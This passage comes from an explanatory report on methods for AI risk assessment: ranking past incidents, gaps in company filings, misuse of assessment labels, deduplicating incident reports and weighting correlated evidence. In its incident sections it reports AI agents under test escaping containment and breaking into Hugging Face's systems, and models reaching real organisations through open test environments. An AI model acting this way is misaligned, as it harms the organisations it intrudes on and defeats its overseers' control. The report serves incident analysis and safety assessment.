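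An assessor also has to decide which past incidents are relevant to a new product. *RiskLens* describes a tool that ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by their relevance to a product, using features such as the technology, the field of use and the type of user. For Fryda, a digital wallet, the tool recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler method based only on similar wording picked a dispute over the training data of an image generator. The chatbot incident comes from another industry, but a wallet could expose private data in the same way, so an assessor who excluded every incident from outside finance would have missed a relevant one.

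The language model GPT-4o compared the two methods and preferred the tool's recommendation in 86.2% of 246 pairs. GPT-4o had also produced the relevance ratings on which the researchers trained the tool, which weakens this result. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 pairs. Twenty-one people with AI experience also tried the tool, and their feedback led to 13 further features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and applicable laws. The study had no control group, so it does not show that the tool improves risk assessments.

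The 13 additions suggest that a short list of features is a poor basis for ruling out an incident. A low rank means only that the tool rated other incidents as more relevant. GPT-4o filled in all eight original features for each of 755 newer products, but the researchers point out that this does not show the entries are accurate.

### When a source is silent

Assessors often search official documents for past harms and find none, but this can be weak evidence that no harm occurred. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how weak, using 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. It matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from the 12 months after the incident.

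Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as specific events. For three more, the company disclosed a direct legal consequence without identifying the incident. For another 278, the filings gave general warnings about AI, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22. The disclosed cases mostly involved formal legal proceedings or large financial losses, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

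The companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a filing is the wrong place to look for a list of harms. Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that any of the 307 incidents met that standard, so their paper does not show that the companies broke the law.

Finding no report of an incident is stronger evidence that none occurred when the source records a larger share of incidents. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI caused an incident. If filings mention 1.3% of incidents and contain no false reports, finding no report lowers that chance only to 49.7%. If they mentioned 90% of incidents, it would lower the chance to about 9%. An entry based on finding no report should therefore name the source and estimate how much of the relevant harm it usually records.

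A source can also cover some types of harm better than others. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. They counted a filing as covering an incident if it mentioned the same type of risk, even if it did not mention the incident itself. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of incidents involving harm to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

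In one such case, independent Turkish media outlets lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, named no risk of this type in its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that system failures hurt the company directly, while damage to a society's news supply may never hurt it. The share of incidents without a match depends on how broadly the researchers match risks, but it would be 26% even if any mention of harm from AI counted.

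Incident databases also have gaps. The AI Incident Database relies on media coverage, so failures that a company noticed and fixed privately are mostly absent. The 307 incidents are also limited to those involving a named organisation that the researchers could trace to a listed US company. Their rate therefore describes well-publicised incidents at large firms, and 167 of the incidents involved Alphabet or Meta.

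Sometimes a source lacks information only because it is too early. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security collected 59 public reports of AI agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and the true delay is probably longer because the count leaves out incidents that companies have yet to disclose. An assessor who finds no reports about a model released last month has therefore learned very little. However, delay does not explain why incidents are missing from company filings, because the share without a substantive disclosure stayed at 97.7% when Chincholikar and Chawla extended their search from 12 months to 24.

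### How the labels can be misused

A team may be tempted to mark an awkward question "not applicable" because that removes it from the list. R-BED adds to the temptation because an unresolved claim about severe harm blocks deployment, while an inapplicable one does not. Srivastava requires a documented justification, but none of the eight rules specifies who must review it. It would make sense to require the same independence for an exemption as for a test result, at least where the possible harm is severe.

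A valid reason for marking a question inapplicable is something that the system cannot do or that cannot happen where it operates. For example, a team can point out that the agent has no payment tool, which a reviewer can confirm. Terms of use that prohibit fraud are not a valid reason, because people can break them. A team also cannot dismiss a harm by showing that the system works as designed, because R-BED treats harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse separately from technical failure, and each needs its own answer.

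A valid reason for an exemption can also stop applying later. Srivastava wants every piece of evidence to list the components it depends on. If a team makes a major change to a component that the evidence critically depends on, the evidence becomes invalid and the claim it supported returns to "unresolved". The same rule would work for exemptions. If someone gives the opening-hours chatbot a refund tool, the question about refunds above its limit should be marked "unknown" until somebody tests it.

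A team can misuse "unknown" to avoid paying for a test or to avoid a result it would have to act on. R-BED discourages this for severe harms but may encourage it for moderate ones. A refuted claim blocks full deployment at any severity, while an unresolved claim blocks it only if the harm is severe or irreversible or the claim is a flat prohibition. A team that suspects a moderate problem is therefore better off not testing for it. Much also depends on who decides that a harm is moderate. Whether reviewers would agree on this is one of the untested hypotheses.

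Explicit abstention has a similar weakness. In the refund example, nobody has data on whether the refund policy harms customers when the agent follows it correctly. Recording this gap openly is better than entering a zero, but the pilot still goes ahead and nothing requires the team to collect the data.

One remedy is to state how much testing would fill the gap. The software in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* calculates how many planted attempts would settle an insufficient result. For one version of the refund system, 19 attempts would be enough, provided the control misses none. A reader who sees "19 attempts needed" next to "unknown" can ask why nobody made them.

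Some tests are not worth their cost. In one of the framework's synthetic cases, a live trial would cost $200,000, but even perfect information about the decision would be worth no more than $88,629 to the company. In another, a test with 59 planted attempts would be worth $364,648, so a company that refused to pay $50,000 for it would be making a mistake by its own accounting. These figures measure only what the information is worth to the company. When customers or strangers bear the harm, a company can have a sound financial reason to leave the entry at "unknown" even though the test would be worth much more to those people than it costs.

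## When several reports describe one event

An assessor looking for evidence that AI agents break into other companies' systems might find a dozen articles from the summer of 2026. The articles could describe twelve break-ins or just one, so the assessor has to count reports, events and causes separately. A *report* is one document or statement about something that happened, such as a news article or a company's blog post. An *event*, which incident databases call an incident, is one occurrence, however many reports describe it. A *cause* is the fault or circumstance that led to an event, and one cause can lead to many events.

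The number of reports about an event mostly shows how much attention it received. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used software to sort 264,776 news reports of AI harms and failures into 54,386 groups, each meant to represent one event. The average group contains about five reports, the largest contains 151, and 30% contain only one. Counting every report as an event would give the most publicised event 151 times the weight of an event reported once, whichever did more harm. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). In July the database's editors numbered a new incident 1604, so quoting 6,173 as the number of incidents overstates it by a factor of about four.

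People also make the opposite mistake of treating an event with only one report as poorly supported. A report by a company that found evidence of a break-in in its own logs is better evidence than fifty articles that quote the report.

Events and causes are just as easy to confuse. Suppose one software fault makes ten cars brake for no reason, and each car causes a crash. The right count is ten for estimating how many people get hurt, but one for estimating how many faults the software has.

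### Grouping reports by hand

Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors give a report an existing incident number only if it describes the same event as the reports already under that number. They also distinguish the date of the event from the date of publication. They use the day of the event if the sources support it, otherwise the day of the earliest harm, and another documented date only if neither is available.

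The exact boundaries of an event are often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm has no clear end because many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, although each family's case could count as a separate event.

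Other failures, such as offensive translations or a chatbot's false statements, recur in nearly the same form too often for editors to log each one. Editors have proposed treating some as *variants*, meaning incidents that have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on record. This is a sensible way to save work, but it groups incidents by cause, so a database that relies heavily on variants can't show how many people a failure affected unless it also counts the variants.

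### Grouping reports by software

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to group reports of the same event. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day first clusters articles about the same event. Language models then discard clusters unrelated to harm from AI and sort the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Finally, a program finds the ten existing entries with summaries most similar to the new cluster's, and a language model checks whether the cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

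Each stage can introduce errors. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit six months after a crash could therefore enter the monitor as a new incident. Two similar events at the same company could end up in one entry, because the program compares short summaries that a language model wrote from no more than three articles. Each article also counts as one vote on whether the event is an incident or a hazard, so an agency story printed in three newspapers counts three times.

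Software that merges reports too readily can combine unrelated events. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues grouped two reports if both matched a third. False matches chained unrelated events together until a single group contained more than 260,000 reports, almost the entire collection. They switched to a stricter rule that adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. This rule can split one event into several groups. On test data with 351 known events, it produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. If the same excess applied to the full collection, the 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 events. But the test data came from two hand-edited databases, so the excess in ordinary news could be quite different.

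Allmendinger and colleagues faced the same choice when they compared AI incidents with company filings. Their records came from three overlapping collections: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They first joined records that shared an incident number or a link to the same article. They then used software to propose groups of similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model to identify which of those described the same event. They counted later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original event. This produced 9,001 incidents, and 1,901 of them had the company filings the study needed from before and after the incident.

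The model was instructed to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event, because wrongly merging them would erase an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This rule suits a study that looks up what each company disclosed about each event, but it is likely to inflate a count of events.

### "Unknown" when no passage supports a value

Allmendinger and colleagues were equally strict about the details of each event. A language model filled in fields such as who supplied the AI system and who suffered the harm, and a second model and a human coder checked samples. Every value needed a word-for-word quotation from the record or a linked article. Without one, the entry was "unknown", even if general knowledge suggested an answer. In 2018, for example, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital.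 The sources do not name the robot's maker, so the entry for the maker is "unknown".

The coding rules also distinguish a missing answer from a question that does not apply. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the student was using it privately for help with homework. No organisation had deployed the chatbot in that conversation, so the deployer field contains "personal use" rather than "unknown".

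Some answers are only bounds. If a source says that a harm had been going on "since at least November 2019", the rules require the analyst to record that month with the note "no later than", so that later analysts know the harm may have started earlier.

### Publication dates and event dates

Late reports are especially misleading in trend charts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a publication date may be the date of an early report, a follow-up or a retrospective comment, or the date a database imported the record. If ten lawsuits in 2026 concern harms from 2023, a chart by publication date wrongly shows a rise in harms in 2026.

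Allmendinger and colleagues measured this delay for incidents where they had both dates. The date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after for a quarter of the incidents. Delays this long also make duplicates harder to find. If one database lists a harm under the day it began and another under the day of a lawsuit, the two records can easily be more than 45 days apart, and the step that groups records by date could miss the pair. A shared link or incident number might still match them, as might a separate check on similar records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

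A wrong date can also give a company credit it does not deserve. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed a type of risk before it caused harm. When they dated every incident by its database date, 106 more incidents seemed to follow a disclosure, because the company had added the warning after the harm began but before the database date. The overall finding barely changed, as the share of incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed either before or after fell from 50% to 47%.

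### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued failures of AI agents and attacks that involve them. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. They proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or a vendor and date, or that had similar titles, and a human curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates, about 19% of the candidates, left 487 records. The researchers also listed which candidates went into each record, so anyone who disagrees with a merger can find and undo it.

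Each record needs at least one source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or the weakness. The researchers keep another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement in a separate file and exclude them from every statistic. They give 457 of the 487 records high confidence and the other 30 medium confidence, because those 30 depend on secondary reports. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation only establishes that a source made a claim, so even "high" does not mean that anyone has independently confirmed the event. A second person reviewed all the records but could see the existing labels, so the paper gives no figure for agreement between reviewers.

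The registry has fields for the size of financial losses, but the researchers left them out of their analysis because too few sources gave a figure. They also left out whether safeguards worked, which is missing from the sources for 390 of the 487 records. If a source does not mention a safeguard, the entry is "unknown", because the system may well have had one. The registry is therefore good evidence that agents cause real harm, but while there is evidence that this harm has a cost, there is no overall figure for it.

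Events of very different sizes can also count equally. A campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious files gets one record, and so does an attack on a single victim.

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining records independent. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the others are demonstrations by researchers or weaknesses reported before anyone exploited them. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm. The share with harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources, so it depends heavily on how much a few websites publish. Kumar and colleagues do not present the 24% as a failure rate, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

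### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a comparison of that year's agent incidents, OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Someone who logged the news as it came out could easily have recorded the event twice, first as an attack by an unidentified AI system and then as an escape by OpenAI's agents.

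An *evidence root* is the original observation or dataset from which one or more reports derive. This event has two main evidence roots. Hugging Face analysed its own log of the attackers' actions, which has more than 17,000 entries. OpenAI later published a technical report that also covers its test environment and what the agents did there before the intrusion, which Hugging Face could not observe.

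METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own reports in August. Neither ran the agents or the systems the agents entered, so any logs they examined almost certainly came from the companies involved. Their reports can add an independent reading of the evidence, but probably not a third evidence root.

Most other accounts repeat what the two companies published. Fortune (2026) reports 17,600 actions and attributes its account to Hugging Face, so its figure comes from the same log and is not independent confirmation. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists both companies' statements among its references. Raftari worked from documents and press reports. The AI Incident Database lists 12 reports under a single entry for the intrusion.

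The OECD's monitor has at least three entries, from 25, 26 and 28 July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) even give different dates for the attack. Other accounts differ too:

| Account | Where its information comes from | Date of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
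| Fortune | Hugging Face | 9–13 July |
| Raftari | Published accounts, mainly OpenAI's report | 10–13 July |
| OECD, 25 July entry | News articles | 11–13 July |
| AI Incident Database | 12 reports | 11 July |
| OECD, 26 July entry | News articles | 22 July |

All these accounts name the same attacker and victim, and their dates are fairly easy to reconcile, though a program that relied on dates might conclude that there were several attacks. In Raftari's chronology, the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment on 9 July and were active against Hugging Face from 10 to 13 July. The date of 11 July is an inference, according to the editor's notes in *インシデント 1604*, the AI Incident Database's Japanese page for the incident. Hugging Face had written that part of the intrusion took place over the weekend before its disclosure, and 11 July was that Saturday. The date of 22 July is the day after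 OpenAI's announcement, so the software probably took it from the news coverage.

The third entry is harder to judge. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds a second victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Editors at the AI Incident Database filed an article about a customer at a second company under the same incident number as the Hugging Face intrusion. An assessor could count one attack or two victims, and either is defensible if the record states which was counted. Counting the OECD's entries would give three, which is wrong for both attacks and victims.

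One report can also cover several events. The 12 reports in the AI Incident Database include an article called "What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us", which, judging by its title, covers more than one incident. If the same article also appears under the other incidents, adding up the reports for each incident counts it more than once.

### Different events with the same cause

Even when reports are merged correctly, the events they describe may not be separate pieces of evidence. In May 2026, the contractor Irregular ran cybersecurity tests on Google's Gemini model. The test environment was meant to be closed but was connected to the internet, and Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, although only after it had gained access.

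How many cases to count depends on the question. An estimate of harm should count three, because three organisations suffered unauthorised access. An estimate of how often test environments are open by mistake may count them as one, because a single configuration error seems to have made all three possible. As evidence of what Gemini does when it reaches a real company by accident, they count for more than one case but less than three independent ones, because they involve the same model and the same series of tests.

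Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July that look much like Google's. Its models also had internet access because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. In one Anthropic case and one Google case, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. This is a good reason to ask whether the two companies used the same contractor or test material, but it does not show that they did. Raftari cautions that the evidence on Gemini does not establish the same technical cause as in the Anthropic incidents. An assessor should record a shared cause only when a source identifies the fault in both cases.

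The count of events behind a cause can also be too low. Anthropic's initial review covered 141,006 test sessions but left out others that contained a fourth incident. That incident dated from January, and the company disclosed it in September.

The Hugging Face intrusion had a different cause from these cases, though it may sound similar in a headline. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier meant to contain them, whereas Google's and Anthropic's models had an open connection from the start. Checking the network settings before each test might well have prevented the Google and Anthropic incidents, but OpenAI also needed to find out whether its agents could defeat the barrier.

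Events can also share part of a cause. OpenAI's report describes two earlier episodes with its agents, one in May and one that led to an outage in early July. Both involved the same piece of internal software as the Hugging Face episode, but the agents got to Hugging Face through a separate weakness. Treating the three episodes as unrelated failures would hide the problem with that software, while treating them as one would suggest that a single repair could have prevented them all.

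### Source levels and "source laundering"

Raftari assigns each important claim about these incidents to one of three levels:

- *Level A* is primary evidence that readers can attribute to a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body.
- *Level B* is reputable secondary reporting that makes clear who is behind each claim.
- *Level C* is unverified synthesis, inference, or wording found only in an AI-generated answer.

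A level C claim can suggest a question to investigate but can't establish a fact. The levels guard against what Raftari calls *source laundering*. An AI-generated answer may put a publisher's name next to a paragraph without showing which sentence that publisher supports, and readers then assume that the source supports the whole paragraph. One such answer about the Hugging Face intrusion was broadly correct, but it included exact totals and government reactions that nobody should accept without a source for each claim. It also described several distinct failures as "escaped virtual containment". Raftari recommends tracing each claim to a dated source with a stable link and keeping observed facts separate from interpretation.

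This could easily happen even with a respected database, as the OECD's date of 22 July shows. The summary containing the date is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD asks readers not to report its entries as the organisation's official views. An assessor who writes "22 July, according to the OECD" gives a probable software error the authority of an intergovernmental organisation. Under Raftari's definitions, the date is level C.

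Source levels describe how close a source is to the event, not how many independent sources there are. Reuters and The Guardian both reported that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but both were relaying Google's account. These two level B reports share one evidence root, Google, which has an obvious interest in the claim.

Level A sources can be biased too. Srivastava's R-BED puts a company's assessment of its own system at the bottom of its scale of independence, while Raftari puts a company's account of its own incident at the top. Both rankings make sense, because the people with the logs know the most about the event and may also have the strongest reason to present it favourably. An assessor should record how close each source is to the event and what interest the people behind it have in the answer.

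Hugging Face and OpenAI are both level A sources on the July intrusion, but they have different records and different interests. Hugging Face published its first account four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents, so OpenAI's version can't have influenced it. Agreement between that account and OpenAI's later report is much stronger evidence than any number of articles that quote one of them.

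## How far dependent reports should move an estimate

An assessor who finds five reports of the same break-in still has to decide how much they raise the probability that it happened. This is easiest to calculate using *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99. To update on a report, the assessor multiplies the odds by the report's *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing that report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

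Suppose the break-in had a 1% probability before any reports came in, and each of five reports has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reports are independent, the assessor multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5 five times, which gives odds of 3,125 to 99, or a probability of about 97%. If four of the reports copy the fifth, the assessor should multiply only once, which gives odds of 5 to 99, or about 5%. Two independent sources would give 20%, and three would give 56%.

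Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one report is mistaken doesn't change how likely the other is to be mistaken. Independent reports can still agree, as two good witnesses usually do because they saw the same thing.

### Two identical reports, two correct answers

In most cases nobody tells the assessor which reports are copies. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that the reports alone cannot settle it. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both say it is true. If the second report copies the first, the probability should be 70%. If the two are independent, it should be

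0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84.5%.

A reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 77%, which is off by 7.2 percentage points either way. A rule that picks its answer partly at random does no better on average. The gap between the two correct answers is modest because there are only two reports. With the five reports of the break-in, it runs from 5% to 97%.

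In computer security, a *Sybil attack* is one participant posing as many. Bara calls a report an *epistemic Sybil* if it adds no information about the question to the reports that the assessor has already accepted. A translation or faithful summary of an accepted report is an epistemic Sybil even if nobody intends to deceive, and AI makes both very easy to produce. An assessor who asks five chatbots to check one press release may get five differently worded answers that contain no new evidence.

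### The effective number of reports

Many reports are neither copies nor independent. Suppose m reports each estimate the same quantity, such as the yearly damage from one kind of attack. The error in each report has two parts, one that comes from a source they all share and one that is the report's own. Let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of the shared part and ν² the variance of each report's own part. Averaging the reports shrinks their own errors but leaves the shared error as it was:

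variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

The correlation ρ between the errors of any two reports is the shared part's fraction of the total:

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

If v = σ² + ν² is the variance of a single report, the first equation becomes

variance of the average = v × [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

The average of n independent reports has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent reports that would carry as much information:

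effective number of reports = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent reports. As the number of reports m grows, their combined worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no number of reports with a correlation of 0.8 can be worth more than 1.25 independent ones.

Survey statisticians have used this correction since at least the 1960s. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) derives it for positive scientific results that share a source of error. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) defines a similar effective number of repeated experiments, which also falls towards 1 as their outcomes become more correlated.

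The formula assumes that all reports are equally precise and that every pair is equally correlated. It would give the wrong result for ten reports if four copied one source and six were independent. In that case, the assessor should first group the reports by source.

The effective number can also replace the raw count in the break-in example. The substitution is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution and the reports all give the same reading, and approximate otherwise.

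| Correlation ρ | Five reports are worth | Limit for any number of reports | Probability of the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None | 97% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation has a large effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the probability from 76% to 28%. Few assessors could tell those two correlations apart by judgement, so a single probability based on a guessed correlation is not very reliable. To measure the correlation, they would need many past cases in which the truth was later established.

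### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara invented such cases. He wrote short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies and asked a small language model to work out the total. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The figures in each memo added up to the true revenue plus a random error, and the model could also misread the memo. Because the companies were fictional, the answers could not have been in the model's training data.

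In the main test, which covered 300 companies, the model read the same memo up to 32 times, and each reading counted as a report. One method combined the reports as if they were independent and produced an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained it in 94.0% of cases with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32. With 32 reports, the typical error was more than five times as large as the method estimated. A second method, which allowed for the shared memo, produced intervals that contained the true revenue in 85% to 94% of cases.

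In another test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the intervals from the first method, which treats reports as independent, contained the true value in 40% of cases, compared with 86% for the second method. When each report had its own memo, both figures were 92.7%, so the first method's poor result came from the shared memo rather than the number of reports.

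The second method's coverage still fell short of 95% because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. Including the error in the memo itself raises the total correlation to about 0.81, so 32 readings were worth only about 1.2 independent reports. The second method had assumed that the reading errors were independent, which would have made the 32 readings worth 2.8 reports. A third method that allowed for the repeated mistakes raised coverage to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this method only after seeing the second fall short, but he estimated the correlation from 100 other companies, so he did not simply fit the method to the results.

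These figures come from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic on synthetic documents, so the correlation of 0.81 should not be reused for news articles or incident reports. If a model read the memos perfectly, each report would be more accurate, but a second report would add nothing because it would always give the same answer as the first.

### Does similar wording reveal a copy?

One apparent remedy is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested this with sets of four reports. In some sets, all four reports came from one memo, and in others, each came from a different memo. A separate program replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, using either similar or different vocabulary, but kept the estimate the same. Software then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

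Changing the vocabulary moved the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four moved it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The software compared only the words of the explanations, and in this test the words held no information about which memo a report came from. The setting that best balanced the two error rates on trial data wrongly merged 62% of the pairs from different memos that were worded alike, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs from the same memo that were worded differently. No other setting brought both error rates below about 85%.

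The test was deliberately artificial, and Bara does not claim that every such method must fail. Newspapers that reprint an agency story often keep whole sentences, so matching text can be good evidence of copying. Different wording is much weaker evidence of independence, especially now that a language model can rewrite an article in seconds.

### When counting each source once loses information

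The opposite mistake is to treat everything from one source as a single report. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that AI systems are conscious from many indicators, cites an example from Wittgenstein. A man who doubts a newspaper story buys a second copy of the same paper to check it, and learns nothing. If he bought a different paper that relied on the same agency report, he would learn a little, though less than from a paper with its own reporter. By the paper's own account, its model treats related indicators as independent and so may count some evidence twice, which is a version of the first mistake.

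A second analysis of the same records can also add information, because the second analyst may catch an entry that the first one missed or a timestamp that the first one misread. METR's and Redwood Research's reports on the Hugging Face intrusion may have added information in this way. But all the analyses together can't contain more information about what happened than the logs do, except for what the analysts bring from other sources.

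Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much error this mistake causes. Each of their artificial problems is a yes-or-no question with two sources. Each source produces three reports, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. Reports from the same source range from fully independent (a dependence of 0) to identical (1). Each problem has an exact correct probability, so the researchers can measure how far any rule's answer is from it. The scores in the table are average squared errors, where 0 is perfect.

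| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Use only each source's first report | Count every report | Use each source's majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.0447 | 0 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0296 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, using only each source's first report harms the estimate more than counting every report. At 0.6, counting every report is worse. Taking the majority view of each source's reports works better than either rule at these middle levels, because a source's first report may differ from the rest. An assessor with several accounts from one organisation should therefore use the majority view rather than rely only on the earliest account.

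The results also show how far off the effective-number formula is for yes-or-no reports, where it is only approximate. At a dependence of 0.3, the formula counts the three agreeing reports as 1.88 independent reports instead of 1.70, and at 0.6 it counts them as 1.36 instead of 1.27. This error of 7% to 10% is small compared with the usual uncertainty about the correlation itself.

Shao and colleagues then gave the problems to four language models, with and without an instruction to count each source once. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. With it, both models followed the instruction in all 744 problems where the reports were in fact independent, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction made its answers worse when the reports were independent and better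 when they were identical.

The prompts stated exactly how strongly the reports depended on one another, which no assessor can expect to know. The good performance of the two larger models therefore shows that they can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they can find out which reports copied others. Still, a blanket instruction to "count each source once" can make a good assessor's estimates worse.

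### How people handle a shared source

People often fail to correct for a shared source even when they know exactly how it affects the reports they see. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, produced equally good estimates. One group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate, the average of A and B, the average of A and C, and the average of A and D. Both groups had the same information, because the second could recover the estimates of B, C and D with simple arithmetic.

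In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of a computer's original estimate and computer A's 12. Averaging the four numbers this group saw gives 9.88, because computer A then has a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The second group's answers were significantly off in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks, and the mistake cost its members almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

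Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrects fully for the shared source) to 1 (takes every number at face value). The median was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. Most people were close to one end or the other, so the median does not describe a typical person. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but barely changed the score (0.65).

Arithmetic was not the main cause of the mistake. The mistake disappeared when people saw only two computers and two numbers, but it returned when they saw more numbers from the same two computers, although the calculation was no harder. It shrank by about half when people switched between tasks with and without a shared source and so had to notice the difference. This suggests that a risk register should list the original source next to each report. Nobody has tested such a column, but it would also draw attention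 to shared sources.

Participants in these experiments had been told how the numbers were produced and had passed a quiz on it. An assessor reading the news gets no such explanation, so the problem may well be worse in practice. Enke and Zimmermann found signs of the same mistake when people read real newspaper articles about overlapping economic forecasts.

People who neglect correlation give too much weight to whatever the shared source says, so they can underestimate risk as well as overestimate it. Ten articles that repeat a company's reassurance, for example, can make a system look too safe. The mistake can also happen with only two opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of their own information when the two overlap, and so counts the overlap twice. An assessor who reads a company's report and then consults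 a chatbot that draws on the same report risks the same mistake.

### Training a model to follow the source

Software could keep track of sources for the assessor. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to do this. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve was open. It also gave each observer's past accuracy and labelled every report as either a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one.

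Ordinary training showed the models the correct probability for individual prompts. The new method added comparisons between prompts. A model's answer should stay the same when a report only repeats old evidence, and a new measurement should change the answer by the same amount however often people have reported the earlier ones.

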